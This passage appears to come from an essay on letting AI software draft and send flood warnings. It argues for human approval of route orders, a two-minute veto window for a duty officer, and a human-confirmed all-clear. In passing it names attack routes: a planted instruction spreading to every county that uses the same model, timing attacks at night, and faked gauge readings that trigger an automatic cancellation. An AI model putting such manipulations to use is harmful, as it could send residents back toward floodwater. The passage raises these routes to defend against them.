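Most warnings can wait a few minutes. Skagit County issued notices for days before its flood crested, so an official could have spent ten minutes checking an AI draft with almost no added risk. Automation also makes it easier for a false alert to reach everyone before a person notices. If many counties use the same model, one fault or planted instruction could affect all of them at once, whereas a tired official's mistake usually affects one county. An attacker can also try repeatedly to influence an automatic system without persuading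 a person.

A reasonable compromise is to let machines send instructions without human approval only when there is too little time to get it and the instruction would do little harm if it were wrong. "Move away from the river and up the hill" could qualify at the campsite if the path is safe. An order to drive out by a particular road should wait for an official's approval, because a wrong route could be fatal.

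The county could also give the duty officer a short time to object. The software would ring the officer as soon as the gauges detected a flood, and if nobody answered within two minutes, it would send the instruction to move uphill. The officer could then stop a false alert without a missed call blocking a real one. An attacker who knew the rule could strike at night, when the officer might not answer, but could do little more than make people move uphill unnecessarily.

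Cancellations need a stricter rule. Lim's system can retract a message automatically within three minutes if its estimate of the risk falls far enough. This would limit the disruption from an accidental error, but someone who made a flooded river look low could use it to send people back towards the water. When its estimate falls, the system should send at most an interim message saying that officials are checking. A person should give the all-clear, and only after using a source the model does not control to confirm that the danger has passed.
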